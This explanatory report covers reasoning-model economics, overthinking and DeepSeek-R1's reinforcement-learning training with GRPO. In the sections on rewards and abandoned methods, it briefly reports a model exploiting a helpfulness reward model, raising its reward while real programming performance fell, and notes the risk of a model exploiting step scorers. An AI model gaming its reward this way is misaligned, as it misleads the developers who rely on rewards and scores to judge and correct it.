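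An average over many tasks also doesn't show how the extra tokens are divided between hard and easy questions. They don't help on a question the model would have answered correctly anyway. Researchers call this overthinking, and *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies that found it even on trivial questions. R1 may show a milder form of it, since it used thousands of tokens on competition problems that it nearly always solved. The DeepSeek team suspects that training with an explicit token budget would widen the gap in reasoning length between easy and hard questions.

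### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks where more reasoning makes answers worse. They wrote simple counting questions that included distractions. A prompt might begin with the fact that the user has an apple and an orange, continue with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and end with the question of how many fruits there are. The answer was always two. In a second version, the distractions were pieces of Python code.

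They varied reasoning length in two ways. In the "controlled" setup, they asked for more or less reasoning, using token limits, phrases such as "think harder", or the built-in effort levels of OpenAI's models. In the "natural" setup, they did not control length, but sampled five responses to each question and compared the shortest with the longest.

With little or no reasoning, every model was almost perfect on the version with probabilities. In both setups, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its chains grew. On the Python version, it fell to about 80% when the model was asked for long reasoning. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest natural responses to 30% on its longest. OpenAI's o3 was more stable. In their chains, models got distracted by the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then returned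 to the details.

When predicting grades, some models that reasoned for longer abandoned sensible initial assumptions and relied on plausible but misleading features of the data. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt largely fixed this. On logic puzzles, several models did better when asked to reason for longer. But without instructions on how long to reason, most models did worse on their longest responses than on their shortest.

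Comparing five responses to the same question rules out the possibility that the long ones are wrong more often because their questions are harder. But a model that has made a mistake may write more because it is stuck, in which case the mistake causes the extra length. Asking for more reasoning is a better test of whether length causes mistakes, even though the requested budget had only a modest effect on how much the models wrote. R1's steep fall on the counting questions did not appear in that test, but Claude Opus 4's fall did, which is the study's strongest evidence that extra reasoning can cause errors.

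Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K. They tested models from 2025. In the newer results for GPT-6 Astra, no increase in effort lowered the overall score, although an average could hide losses on particular tasks. The problem extends beyond puzzles, because prompts often contain irrelevant text in practice, for instance when a search tool returns documents only loosely related to the question.

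Whether longer reasoning helps seems to depend partly on training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about sound, and its accuracy collapsed as its reasoning grew longer. After ordinary reinforcement learning, its results were erratic and longer reasoning had no clear benefit. When training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning process, accuracy rose steadily with length to a peak of 76.5%.

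### Ways to make a model write less

During training, a length penalty subtracts a little from the model's reward for each token it generates. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and the penalty is 0.02 points per 1,000 tokens. A 20,000-token chain that is right 90% of the time earns 0.50 on average, while a 2,000-token chain that is right half the time earns 0.46, so training favours the longer chain. If the penalty doubles, the longer chain earns 0.10 and the shorter one 0.42, so training favours the shorter chain. The right size for the penalty depends on how much more accurate the longer reasoning is, which varies from question to question.

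In the audio study, adding a penalty on overthinking raised peak accuracy from 76.5% to 77.1% and reduced the best chain length to about 35 to 40 tokens. But results from such short chains are weak evidence of how a penalty would affect competition problems that take 18,000 tokens. DeepSeek used length penalties in training V4. Such penalties could make the remaining text harder to read.

A token budget limits the length of the chain when someone uses the model. If the budget is only a request in the prompt, the model may not follow it closely, as the modest effect in Gema and colleagues' tests shows. A hard limit always holds, because the software cuts the chain off and makes the model answer. But it saves the most tokens on the problems that need long chains. A limit of 8,000 tokens would leave most of R1's chains on the simplest competition problems intact but cut off most of those on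 the hardest.

With an effort setting, developers choose a general level of reasoning and leave its allocation to the model. Giving up the last point or two of performance is usually the least damaging way to save tokens. GPT-6 Astra wrote 53% fewer tokens at high effort than at maximum and took 58% less time, but scored two points lower on the index. At low effort, it wrote 81% fewer tokens than at maximum but scored 14 points lower. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 used 13.1 million tokens at low effort and 143.7 million at maximum, with scores from 58 to 66 on an older version of the index. The second-highest setting scored 65 and cost $2.72 per task, compared with $3.76 for the highest.

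Early stopping ends a chain once further reasoning seems unlikely to help, for example when the model has reached the same interim answer several times. It would suit the counting questions, where models considered the simple answer and then rejected it. But it is hard to tell when a model has finished making progress. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), examines charts from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Some of the performance curves go flat and then rise sharply at the end, because the model did not submit its answer until the last possible moment. It must have been making progress during the flat stretch, and a rule that stopped it there would have lost that progress.

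Developers can also train later models to reason more concisely. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that Anthropic substantially shortened Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. According to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, Claude Opus 4.5 at high effort scored 4.3 points above Sonnet 4.5 with 48% fewer tokens. Using fewer tokens need not lower scores, but these gains come from a better model as well as shorter reasoning.

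### Whether reasoning will stay expensive

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place on the index at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Astra wrote about 27,000 output tokens per task, at a cost of $3.26, and Fable wrote about 78,000, at a cost of $7.63. A model that uses fewer tokens can still cost more. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 used 48 million tokens to complete the index and GPT-5.1 used 81 million, but Claude cost $1,498 and GPT-5.1 cost $859 because Claude's price per token was higher.

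Ord argues that reasoning will remain a heavy expense. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but each chain of thought costs money every time a model writes one. If most of the gain from reasoning requires chains 30 times as long, each use costs about 30 times as much, however many customers there are. Ord also estimates that developers would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the improvement from 100 times as much computation during use. They could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training, but it no longer is, so he expects most further gains from it to require ever longer chains.

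Epoch AI agrees that these gains come largely from longer output, but doubts that the extra cost will last, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold per year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of very roughly five to ten per year, as smaller models learn from larger ones, reasoning chains get shorter and chips improve. It warns that small models trained this way seem more brittle and may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

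Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because Ord derived it from the slopes of a few published curves, including one from a chart whose axis had no numbers. Newer methods of reinforcement learning can also give a curve more than twice as steep. This objection convincingly weakens Ord's forecast about training, but it doesn't affect his point that every use of a long chain costs money.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured both trends using data from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the token price at the time, which captures the effect of longer chains better than the price per token does. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 per year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and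 11.7 on a mock AIME (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the estimate was 4.7, but it rests on only 13 data points, and the interval includes the possibility that the cost did not fall.

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. The two trends are compatible. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a small improvement needs a hundred times as much, the improved result costs ten times more. The researchers note that a single run of SWE-bench Verified now costs thousands of dollars on some models, which makes independent testing hard for small academic groups.

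Prices fell very unevenly, by a factor of about 31 per year for the highest range of GPQA scores and only 1.7 for the lowest. Competition and cheaper chips account for part of the fall. To estimate the effect of better methods alone, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models with public weights, which anyone can offer at close to cost, and divided out the improvement in hardware. The remaining fall was by a factor of about three per year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this estimate half the weight in its own measure of efficiency progress, and attributes the much larger falls reported elsewhere partly to hardware, pricing and extra spending on training.

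The finding that the best models are rising in cost is based on even less data, with only five to seven record-holding models per benchmark. Part of the rise may also be a one-time effect, because the period includes the move from models that answered directly to reasoning models, which give much longer responses.

Epoch AI's answer applies to customers who will want today's level of ability a year from now, and they will probably pay much less for it. Ord's concern is more pressing for customers who always want the best available model. Whether AI will be affordable also depends on how its cost compares with paying a person.

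Ord used METR's chart for AI agents to compare their costs with a human engineer's, dividing the cost of each task by the hours the engineer would need for it. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, the latter matching the engineer's hourly rate. He found moderate evidence that these hourly costs were rising as models improved, but warned that the chart covered few models and that the costs for OpenAI's models looked like overestimates.

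Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion. It found that the cost of AI relative to human labour, on tasks at the limit of each model's ability, did not rise from one leading model to the next. Longer tasks that the models completed were no more expensive relative to human labour than shorter ones. When it capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete still doubled about every three months.

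The disagreement comes partly from treating all growth in token use as the same. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood Research separates spending more on the same task from doing larger tasks. A program that would take an engineer eight hours requires more text than one that would take an hour, but it also saves more wages. When the task is fixed, each doubling of spending adds only the same number of points, and eventually fewer. The results with a spending cap are good evidence that recent progress has not depended mainly on spending more on the same task.

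Costs have moved in both directions among the newest models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra launched at 2.5 times the price per token of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used fewer tokens, so its cost per task on the index at maximum effort was only about 60% higher. Its score was six points higher. At low effort, it cost $0.82 per task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 used about 70% more tokens than version 5, and version 5.2 then cut the price of output by a fifth.

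## How DeepSeek trained a model to reason without human-written examples

DeepSeek-R1's long chains of thought originated in an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to write them by trial and error. DeepSeek gave it questions and checked its final answers, but never showed it a worked solution during this training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on both models, explains this choice with the hypothesis that imitating human reasoning may keep a model from finding better ways to reason. Human-written solutions also tend to leave out the checking and changes of mind that led to them.

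### Copying solutions, filtering them and grading steps

Earlier developers mostly began by fine-tuning a model on human-written solutions. They often then trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people will prefer.

In STaR, a method that Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, the model writes its own training examples, which are chains of thought for questions with known answers. The developers fine-tune the model on the chains that reach the right answer and discard the others, so wrong chains have no effect on training. They then repeat the process with the improved model.

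*DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared training on chains sampled only from the original model, as it was before this training, with training on new chains sampled from the model as it changed. The two methods did about equally well at first, but new chains worked clearly better later, once the model differed more from the original.

Other researchers rewarded each step rather than only the final answer. A process reward model scores each step, so training can target the step where a solution went wrong. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, each token gets credit for its own step and all later steps. But someone has to decide what counts as a step and build a model that can judge it.

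*DeepSeekMath* also introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the reinforcement-learning method later used for R1-Zero. The paper's 7-billion-parameter model reached 88.2% on GSM8K and 51.7% on MATH. Unlike R1-Zero, this model learned from worked solutions before reinforcement learning and had its responses scored by a trained reward model.

### The base model, the prompt and the questions

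R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model already trained to predict text on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. "Without human-written examples" therefore describes only the training that followed. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the pretraining text included a great deal of mathematics and code, which contained many examples of reasoning. Some web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose.

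The prompt was a short template describing a conversation in which an assistant first thinks through a problem and then gives the answer, each inside its own pair of tags. It contained no instructions on how to think, such as to check the work or try a second approach.

Every question had an answer that a program could check.

| Subject | Questions | How the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Compares the final number, expression or equation with the reference answer |
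| Programming contests | 17,000 | Runs the code on test cases |
| Science | 22,000 | Compares the chosen option with the right one |
| Logic | 15,000 | Compares the option or number with the right one |

The supplement also mentions 8,000 bug-fixing problems from real software projects. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to check them automatically.

The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. Neither depended on what the reasoning contained. DeepSeek avoided trained reward models for these questions because a model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. This happened during its work on R1, when the model was trained against a reward model for helpfulness and its reward kept rising while its performance on programming contests fell.

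### How GRPO turns rewards into learning

For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses and compares each one with the rest of the group. The result of the comparison is the response's advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a group has four responses and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, and their population standard deviation is about 0.433. The right response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong response has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes the first response more likely and the other three less likely.

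Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a pointless detour in a correct response and discourages a good step in a wrong one. Useful steps are reinforced overall only because, across many groups of responses, they appear more often in correct responses than in wrong ones.

If all four responses are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about the question from that group. (The standard deviation is also zero, so software typically adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The format reward cancels out in the same way once every response uses the tags.

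This limits what the model can learn from very hard questions. If it solves a problem one time in 100, about 85% of groups of 16 responses will contain no right answer. Questions that it always solves contribute nothing either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a text on training practice, treats groups whose responses are all right or all wrong as a failure of the training signal. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, filters out such groups, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses it for this purpose.

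The full objective adds two safeguards. GRPO adjusts the weights to maximise the average, over all questions and responses, of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

Here A is the advantage, and ρ is the response's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets how much D counts. If s is the reference copy's probability for the response divided by the current model's, then D = s − log s − 1, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise.

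The ratio ρ matters because the model changes while it is still learning from old responses. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, with one update per batch, so by the last batch the model had been updated 15 times since it produced the responses. Clipping removes the incentive to keep raising the probability of a good response once ρ passes 1 + ε, or to keep lowering the probability of a bad one once ρ falls below 1 − ε.

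In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε to 10, a very loose limit. It applies to a good response only once that response has become 11 times as likely, and it never applies to a bad one. DeepSeek found that a tighter limit stopped the model from learning from many tokens, while a looser one could make training unstable.

The penalty for diverging from the reference copy was also weak. For R1-Zero, β was 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the copy with the latest model every 400 steps. Some later systems, including *Reasoning Curriculum* and *AgentMath* (2025), drop this penalty to encourage exploration.

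GRPO's main advantage over PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older standard method, is that it needs less memory and computation. PPO usually trains a second network of similar size to predict the eventual reward from a partial response. That prediction is especially hard for long chains of thought, because the model may later reject what it has written. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead. When DeepSeek compared the methods on MATH, PPO did much worse at its usual settings but nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning. R1-Zero's results therefore probably came more from the base model, the questions and the rewards than from GRPO itself.

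### What changed during training

Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 responses to each. Over 10,400 steps, the model learned from about 5.3 million responses. DeepSeek says this was 1.6 passes through the data, which would imply about 208,000 questions, more than twice as many as the supplement lists. The list may be incomplete, or DeepSeek may count passes differently.

On AIME 2024, R1-Zero's pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is right, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The average human participant scored 37.8%. Majority voting raised the model's score to 86.7%.

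The base model could have seen AIME 2024 problems, since its training data runs to July 2024. DeepSeek removed text that matched test questions word for word but acknowledges that paraphrases may remain. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad from later in 2024, so memorisation is unlikely to explain much of the gain.

On MATH, which sorts problems into five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. Accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from about 55% to 90% on level 5. The model could already solve more than half of the hardest problems near the start, so most groups of answers probably included some it could learn from.

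Responses also grew much longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the lengths, in characters, of the base model's and R1-Zero's responses to the same 500 MATH questions.

| Response | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 621 | 4,965 |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 |

At training step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it reports that both response length and performance then jumped. *DeepSeek-R1* therefore goes too far in attributing the growth in thinking time "solely" to the model's own adaptation, even though the training did not reward length.

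DeepSeek also looked for signs that the model was checking its work. Three experts chose ten "reflective" words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. The increase may not reflect a large change in how the model reasons, because the list also includes "but" and "however", and responses to the MATH questions became about eight times as long. If DeepSeek did not adjust the count for length, a typical passage may have contained no more of these words at the end of training than at the beginning.

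The increased use of "wait" is harder to explain by length alone. The word was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common only after step 8,000. DeepSeek takes this as evidence that the model learns different kinds of reflection at different stages. But the rise came at nearly the same time as the increase in maximum length, and the published curves cannot show how much of it the higher limit caused. In the paper's best-known example, an intermediate version is solving an equation with nested square roots when it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts again from the original equation.

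R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek trained R1 in several further stages, partly to fix this.

### The bill and the failed attempts

DeepSeek gives a cost of $294,000 for the two models, assuming a rental price of $2 per hour for each of its H800 chips.

| Stage | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for R1's fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
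| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Training R1-Zero used 512 chips for about 198 hours and cost roughly four cents for each response it learned from. That cost covers only the last stage of a much larger project. It excludes earlier experiments with a smaller model and the training of the base model, without which the method would not have worked.

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their responses grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves instead of using the extra length. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters did improve, and DeepSeek recommends large models for this kind of training.

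But size can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek later used the same method to train Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that its developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. DeepSeek chose this model because it came out in August 2024, before OpenAI's o1, so it could not have learned from a reasoning model's output. Liu and colleagues raised a newer 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's AIME score from 16.7% to 43.3% with 27 hours of training on eight chips, though that is only eight more right answers.

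They also trained a general model with 3 billion parameters, whose average over five mathematics benchmarks rose only from 3.3% to 6.8%. After extra pretraining on mathematical text, the same model rose from 6.0% to 14.8%. A base model's pretraining data seems to matter as well as its size.

DeepSeek also abandoned process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning. It had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and judging whether a step was right. Models did not label steps reliably enough, and people could not label enough of them. The model being trained could also learn to exploit the scorer, which DeepSeek wanted to avoid. Process reward models were still good at picking the best of several finished responses, but in large-scale training the benefit did not justify the extra computation.

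The other abandoned method was Monte Carlo tree search, which helped AlphaGo master the game of Go. The model splits its answer into parts and explores several continuations of each, while a second network estimates which are promising. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend from each point, but then the model could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The second network was also hard to train well enough for the model to keep improving. DeepSeek says these failures do not show that either method is incapable of producing a good reasoning model.

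### Whether the training formula made responses longer

Many people took R1-Zero's growing responses as a sign that it was learning to think more deeply. Liu and colleagues argue that part of the growth may come from a flaw in GRPO. In *DeepSeekMath*'s formula, each response's contribution is divided by its number of tokens. With the advantages from the example above, each token then gets the following weight:

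| Response | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right (advantage 1.73) | 0.0173 | 0.00173 |
| Wrong (advantage −0.58) | −0.0058 | −0.00058 |

If one wrong response is ten times as long as another, it gets a tenth of the penalty per token, so training discourages it less. The formula also reinforces short correct responses more strongly than long ones.

Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes the division by length. When they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using each method, responses grew longer with both as rewards rose. With ordinary GRPO, they kept growing after rewards had begun to rise more slowly, while with Dr. GRPO they levelled off. Wrong responses to test questions were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same.

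*RL in Name Only* (2025) reports a similar bias and finds that a model trained on both right and wrong responses writes more than one trained only on right ones. Switching to PPO does not necessarily avoid the problem, because all five open-source implementations that Liu and colleagues examined also divided by response length. *AgentMath* still divided by length in December 2025. However, *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected method to repeat experiments on learning from right and wrong responses, and the trends in performance stayed the same.

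Whether this flaw affected R1-Zero is less certain. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a whole and does not divide by length. But *DeepSeek-R1* also discusses clipping for individual tokens, which suggests that the software may have used the older, token-by-token formula. R1-Zero's correct responses also became eight times as long, even though the bias favours short responses when the answer is correct. A habit of writing more could have spread from wrong responses to correct ones, but the extra length probably also helped the model find answers. The flaw is a plausible cause of some of the growth, but nobody has measured how much.

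Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to very hard and very easy questions. In a group of 16 responses with one correct, the standard deviation is 0.24, compared with 0.5 in an evenly split group, so dividing by it roughly doubles the first group's weight relative to the second's.

### "Aha" before reinforcement learning

The "aha moment" also partly predated reinforcement learning. When Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's template, its responses already contained phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". To detect reflection, they searched for a short list of phrases and had another model check the responses, because either method alone produced false positives. Reflection was more frequent in R1-Zero's responses than in the base model's, so reinforcement learning made an existing behavior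 more common. This does not show whether it also adds reasoning that the base model lacks.

Reflection was not a reliable sign of a better answer. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 R1-Zero responses to each question in a set and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Reflection could still be useful, since a model may reconsider mainly when its reasoning has already gone wrong. It could also have helped the model discover good solutions during training, which this comparison does not test.

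Liu and colleagues also warn that a poor template can exaggerate the gains from reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five benchmarks with no template but only 7.9% with R1-Zero's. Training then raised its average to about 40%, but about 25 points of that gain only recovered the score lost to the template. By contrast, R1-Zero's template helped DeepSeek-V3-Base, which often continued the text instead of answering when it had no template. Reinforcement learning corrected most of that model's wrong answers on MATH, even though more of R1-Zero's responses broke the required format, so better formatting alone does not explain the improvement.

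## Whether reasoning found by reinforcement learning beats human-written reasoning

DeepSeek claims that a model can learn to reason without worked solutions. According to the abstract of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, its model also outperforms "counterparts trained through conventional supervised learning on human demonstrations". Testing that second claim would require training a model on human reasoning and comparing it with DeepSeek's.

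DeepSeek expects such a result because human solutions tend to leave out the steps where people check their work, and because copying those solutions may keep a model from finding better methods. Either reason could be true without the other. If only the first is right, human reasoning would make good training material as long as people wrote all of it down.

### Three models from one base

DeepSeek-V3, R1-Zero and R1 all started from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. V3 is a general assistant that answers without a long chain of thought. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using only reinforcement learning, and trained R1 in several stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

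| Benchmark | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese olympiad) | 43.2 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
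| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 75.9 | 68.9 | 84.0 |
| IF-Eval (following explicit instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (writing and open questions) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

*Scores in per cent. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates in pairwise comparisons.*

R1-Zero solved about 12 more of the 30 AIME problems than V3 and scored twice as high on the Chinese olympiad. But V3 is far ahead on tasks that R1-Zero's reward did not cover. IF-Eval consists of instructions that a program can check, such as to summarise a passage in XML in fewer than four sentences. R1-Zero scored 46.6% on it, below even the base model's 58.6%. Its very low score on Aider-Polyglot may have a similar cause, because that test requires edits in a set format. On SWE-bench Verified, the other software test, it was level with V3.

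DeepSeek calls both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning indispensable, because fine-tuning can teach tasks, such as creative writing, that have no reliable automatic reward.

### What V3 learned from

V3 learned to reason partly from an R1 model, so its 39.2% doesn't show the effect of training on human reasoning alone. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek distilled reasoning from one of its R1-series models into V3, including R1's habits of checking and reflection, which notably improved V3's reasoning. A survey titled *DeepSeek* (2025) adds that V3's fine-tuning set held 1.5 million examples. Models derived from internal versions of R1 wrote the reasoning examples, and an older DeepSeek model, V2.5, supplied the rest.

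The AIME comparison is therefore between a model trained by reinforcement learning and a model partly trained on a related model's output. The gap could be larger or smaller than it would be if the second model had been trained on human-written reasoning instead. V3 may have improved by learning from R1's chains, which would narrow the gap. But V3 was also meant to be a general assistant that gives fairly direct answers, which would widen the gap because written reasoning helps so much on competition problems.

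The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* has no table or figure comparing R1-Zero with a model trained on human-written chains. It does state that models distilled from a strong teacher "consistently outperform those trained directly on human-generated data", citing earlier work on distillation, but the results that follow include no model trained on human reasoning. It also says the paper demonstrates that fine-tuning may hinder a model from developing good reasoning strategies. This hypothesis is reasonable, but DeepSeek has not tested it.

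### What a fair test would need

A fair test would train three copies of one base model on the same problems: one on human-written chains, one on model-written chains, and one by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. The two sets of chains would need to be about equally long, because a model taught to write more may do better for that reason alone. The researchers would also have to report how much computation each copy used.

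The human-written chains should include both polished solutions, the kind developers have usually had, and transcripts of people thinking aloud, including their false starts and second thoughts. The transcripts would test DeepSeek's explanation. If they worked as well as a model's own chains, the problem with human solutions would be what people leave out. If the model's chains still worked better, that would support the second reason, that models can find better methods than people.

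Such experiments may be rare because long reasoning is expensive for people to write. The mathematical examples in R1's later fine-tuning data average about 6,100 tokens each. People could write a thousand chains of that length, or about six million tokens, but hardly the roughly four billion tokens in R1's full set of reasoning examples.

### Copying chains that a model wrote

DeepSeek published scores for three intermediate versions of R1, which are good evidence on the related question of how well the same base model does when it learns by imitating a reasoning model's chains of thought.

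| Version | Training | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on thousands of rewritten R1-Zero chains | 59.0 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on Dev1 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| Dev3 | Base model fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 64.6 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on Dev3 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 |

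*Scores in per cent.*

Dev3 is the most informative of these. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek trained it from the base model rather than from Dev2. About 600,000 of its training examples were reasoning chains written by Dev2 that had reached the right answer. By imitation alone, Dev3 scored 78.1% on the AIME, level with R1-Zero's 77.9%. Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't prevent a model from reasoning well. The content of the examples matters a great deal, and Dev3's were long chains that contained checks.

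Training on just a few thousand examples greatly improved AIME scores. R1-Zero scored 15.6% at the start of its training, while Dev1, which started from the same base model and was trained to imitate R1-Zero's rewritten chains, reached 59.0%. Dev1 also scored nearly 20 points higher than V3, which had learned from far more examples, though most of that difference may come from the length of the chains.

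These results don't make reinforcement learning unnecessary. Reinforcement learning had added 15 points to Dev2's AIME score, and Dev3 learned from Dev2, so it was imitating reasoning that a model had first found by trial and error.

The same holds for smaller models. DeepSeek trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples, and another with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science.

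| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, vote of 64 samples | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

*Accuracy in per cent.*

Here imitation did better on every benchmark, by more than 25 points on the AIME. However, the distilled model learned from chains written by a far larger model, whose training had already used the compute needed to find good reasoning. DeepSeek concludes that distillation takes less compute and works better for making a small model reason, but that going beyond human ability may still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning. It did not apply reinforcement learning to the distilled models, but expects this would improve them substantially.

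Two projects from early 2025, s1 and LIMO, showed that such imitation can work with few examples. Each fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on at most about a thousand examples that people had carefully selected, and each model solved more than half of the AIME 2024 problems. However, much or all of the reasoning in those examples came from other models. The chains in s1 came from one of Google's Gemini reasoning models, and LIMO chose its chains from candidates that included output from DeepSeek-R1. The results are therefore weaker evidence that good examples can replace reinforcement learning than people sometimes suggest. Both projects also started from a Qwen model already trained to follow instructions, so the fine-tuning examples don't account for all of the resulting models' ability.

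This fits the earlier finding by Li, Cao and colleagues that the overall structure of long example chains matters more than whether each step is correct. If a few hundred examples can teach that structure, a few hundred full transcripts of human problem-solving might teach it too.

### Reinforcement learning against fine-tuning on one task

Reinforcement learning also worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, which is too old to have learned from a reasoning model's output. On the 2025 AIME, held after the base model's release, the model trained this way still outscored the version fine-tuned by Qwen2-Math-7B's developers, 18.1% to 4.6%. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce useful reasoning without a reasoning model to copy, but weaker evidence that it beats fine-tuning, because a different company trained the fine-tuned version with its own data and for its own purposes.

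Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel is All You Need*, controlled the comparison more closely, though with unusual models that read and write only images. A question appears as a picture of text, and the model draws each step of its working onto the picture. A model with 130 million parameters initially solved 23.7% of a set of word problems. GRPO raised its accuracy to 84.6%, while supervised fine-tuning with the same amount of computation reached at most 39.0%.

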